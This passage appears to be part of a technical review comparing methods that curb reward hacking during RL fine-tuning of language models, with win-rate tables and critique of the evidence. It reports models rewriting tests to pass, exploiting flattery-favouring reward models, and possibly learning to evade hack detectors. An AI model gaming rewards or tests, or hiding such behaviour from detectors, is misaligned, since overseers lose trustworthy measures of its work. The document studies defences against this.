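The second advantage changes sign because SignCert-PO, unlike ordinary down-weighting, lets weights fall below zero. In each batch, it sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of answers have radii smaller than $\varepsilon$. If this share is 40 per cent, the update reverses direction for 40 per cent of answers, including some that scored below the mean and become more likely.

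The method uses no information from outside the reward model, so it takes little compute but is limited in what it can detect. If the reward model confidently gives high scores to flattery, a flattering answer can have a large radius and keep almost all of its advantage. Ono and colleagues expect hacks to be outliers in feature space, and they show the method suppressing hacks in a toy problem with eight answers, designed so that the hacks are outliers.

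In the language-model experiments with SignCert-PO, the size of the advantage mattered more than the distance in feature space. On the summarisation task with Pythia 1B, the policy's answers beat the reference summaries 21.0 per cent of the time after Dr. GRPO and 60.0 per cent after SignCert-PO. A version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3 per cent, which is 85 per cent of the gain over Dr. GRPO. So much of the benefit comes from giving less weight to small differences in reward, which GRPO magnifies by dividing by the standard deviation.

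### Results on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm

In these experiments, a stronger model, rather than human judges, labelled the pairs of answers used to train the reward model and later compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent. The fourth column shows the best of three other methods designed to limit reward hacking, including an ensemble of reward models.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
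|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Dr. GRPO left both models worse than before training, but SignCert-PO did not. On TL;DR, SignCert-PO led Dr. GRPO by 39 points with Pythia 1B but only 1.3 with Qwen2.5 3B. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO scored 89.0 per cent and Dr. GRPO 87.3, in a single run of each.

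The large gain with Pythia 1B also depended on the setting, and disappeared when the method reversed only 10 per cent of advantages (a win rate of 20.3 per cent). Ono and colleagues chose the settings for all methods using the stronger model's judgements on the evaluation prompts. In practice, developers don't have unlimited access to the true preferences and may choose worse settings. The method can also make results worse. When the researchers trained the reward model on 2.3 million pairs, which they believe made it overfit, SignCert-PO won 43 to 56 per cent of comparisons, depending on the setting, while Dr. GRPO won 64 per cent.

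Simpler remedies achieve much of the gain. Dr. GRPO with Pythia 1B peaked at 55.8 per cent before it collapsed to 21.0, so stopping training at the peak would have kept most of the improvement. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers during training raised Dr. GRPO's final result to 57.6 per cent, and combining this with SignCert-PO gave 62.3.

### Correcting for known error rates

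Developers can also measure how often a verifier is wrong and correct for it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, first use labelled answers to estimate the true-positive rate TPR and the false-positive rate FPR. With $J = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, they replace each reward $r$ of 0 or 1 by

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

The average reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the verifier accepts correct answers with probability TPR and wrong answers with probability FPR. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, had an estimated TPR of 0.608 and FPR of 0.020, so $J = 0.588$. The reward is then 1.67 for an accepted answer and −0.03 for a rejected one.

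The correction has very little effect once the algorithm subtracts the group mean, because the FPR cancels and the advantage under Dr. GRPO becomes $(r_i-\bar r)/J$. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same two rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1.70. It adds information about the verifier, but it can't change the sign of any advantage or the relative weight of any two answers.

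The researchers point out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels even this factor. For GRPO, they therefore also replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. This can change the weights of prompts, but the estimate is unreliable in their groups of five answers. If AceMath accepts four of the five, the formula gives a variance of −0.32. The algorithm then uses a small positive minimum, and dividing by such a small number can make the advantages very large.

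With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent with AceMath as the reward model, and from 64.0 to 68.5 per cent with another. Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.3 points with each reward model. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The correction only rescales the advantages, so these gains can't come from better information. One possible explanation is that the correction doesn't rescale the KL penalty, which therefore counts for less relative to the reward. Multiplying the advantages by 1.70 has the same effect on this balance as lowering the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.0059. A run with this lower coefficient and no correction would test the explanation.

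Chance could also explain why the full correction improved GRPO by 2.7 and 2.8 points. Correcting the rewards without changing GRPO's divisor should have no effect, yet accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the 3.7-point drop as evidence that the divisor also needs correcting. But the updates should be identical under their own theory, so the drop more likely shows how much equivalent runs can differ, and it is larger than either improvement from the full correction.

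If the estimated rates are wrong, the average update under Dr. GRPO is $J/\hat J$ times its correct length, where $\hat J$ is the estimate of $J$. For example, with a true value of 0.46 and an estimate of 0.40, the update is 15 per cent too long. Modest errors therefore change the speed of training but not its direction, unless the estimate has the wrong sign. With 747 correct and 747 wrong answers, El Mansouri and colleagues can guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that $\hat J$ is within 18.4 per cent of the true value for AceMath.

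This guarantee covers answers like those in the sample, where the researchers made the wrong answers by altering correct ones. It doesn't cover a trick the policy learns later, and the correction also makes the updates towards such a trick 1.70 times as large.

### Subtracting a reference and squashing the result

Another approach reduces the incentive to pursue extreme scores. Preference As Reward, a method from 2025, transforms the reward model's score before computing advantages. In its simplest form, with one reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, the new reward is

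$$r' = \sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sigmoid of the answer's score minus the reference's score is the predicted probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. Subtracting the reference's score before applying the sigmoid places the steep part of the curve near that score. Without the sigmoid, the subtraction would have no effect in a group method, because a constant added to every score cancels when the group mean is subtracted.

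If the reference scores 2, answers with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 10 get rewards of 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. Raising the score from 2 to 4 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 10 adds only 0.018. This helps if very high scores are mostly errors. But the transformation never changes the order of two answers, so a hack that scored higher than an honest answer still gets a higher reward.

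GRPO's division can undo the squashing. Suppose four answers score 9, 9, 10 and 10, with the same reference. After the transformation, subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of about ±0.0003. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into ±1, the same as without squashing. Bounded rewards therefore work better with Dr. GRPO, or with a divisor computed over the whole batch.

### The KL penalty as an alternative

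A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the original without requiring anyone to describe a hack, but it helps only if the original model rarely hacked. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first update, so staying close to the original offered little protection. Hacking still became dominant even though training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

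The KL penalty works well with squashed rewards. With squashing, raising a score from 6 to 10 adds only 0.018 to the reward. At a KL coefficient of 0.01, the penalty cancels that gain once the answer becomes about six times as likely as under the original model. Without squashing, the same improvement would add 4 to the reward, more than any likely penalty.

SignCert-PO doesn't replace the penalty either. With Pythia 1B and a penalty coefficient of 0.001, quality collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO with the same penalty. Raising the coefficient for Dr. GRPO kept the policy closer to the original model, but Dr. GRPO's best quality remained below SignCert-PO's.

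In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual KL penalty acts on every token's probability, so it also restricts harmless changes. They train a reward model to discard features unrelated to human preferences, then penalise answers whose remaining features are outliers compared with those of the original model's answers. In their experiments, hacks were consistently such outliers. The policy can change its wording freely as long as these features stay in the normal range, but a hack whose features also stay in that range would escape the penalty.

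### Small models and familiar hacks

Most of this evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest had 8 billion. SignCert-PO's gains on TL;DR were smallest where ordinary training already worked well, so the results for small models may overstate the benefit for large ones. Larger models may also find hacks that these experiments didn't include.

Some methods also require developers to know the hacks in advance. Wu and Tang's sentence pairs don't mention programming, but the researchers chose the shortcut direction by comparing how closely three directions tracked hacking in their testbed, where they also tuned the penalty strength on Phi. They couldn't have made the comparison for a hack that nobody had recognised. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a trained model's implicit reward and removes the features responsible for hacking, but it needs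 a small set of examples of each kind of hack to identify those features. Training against any detector also risks teaching the model to avoid detection instead of giving up the hack.

When developers know the hack, they can often remove the opportunity for it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying write access to the tests is generally simpler than their method. It also worked better. When trained without that access, Phi solved 15.2 per cent of the LeetCode problems and Llama solved 6.8 per cent, compared with 12.0 and 5.1 per cent when trained with access and the multiplicative penalty.
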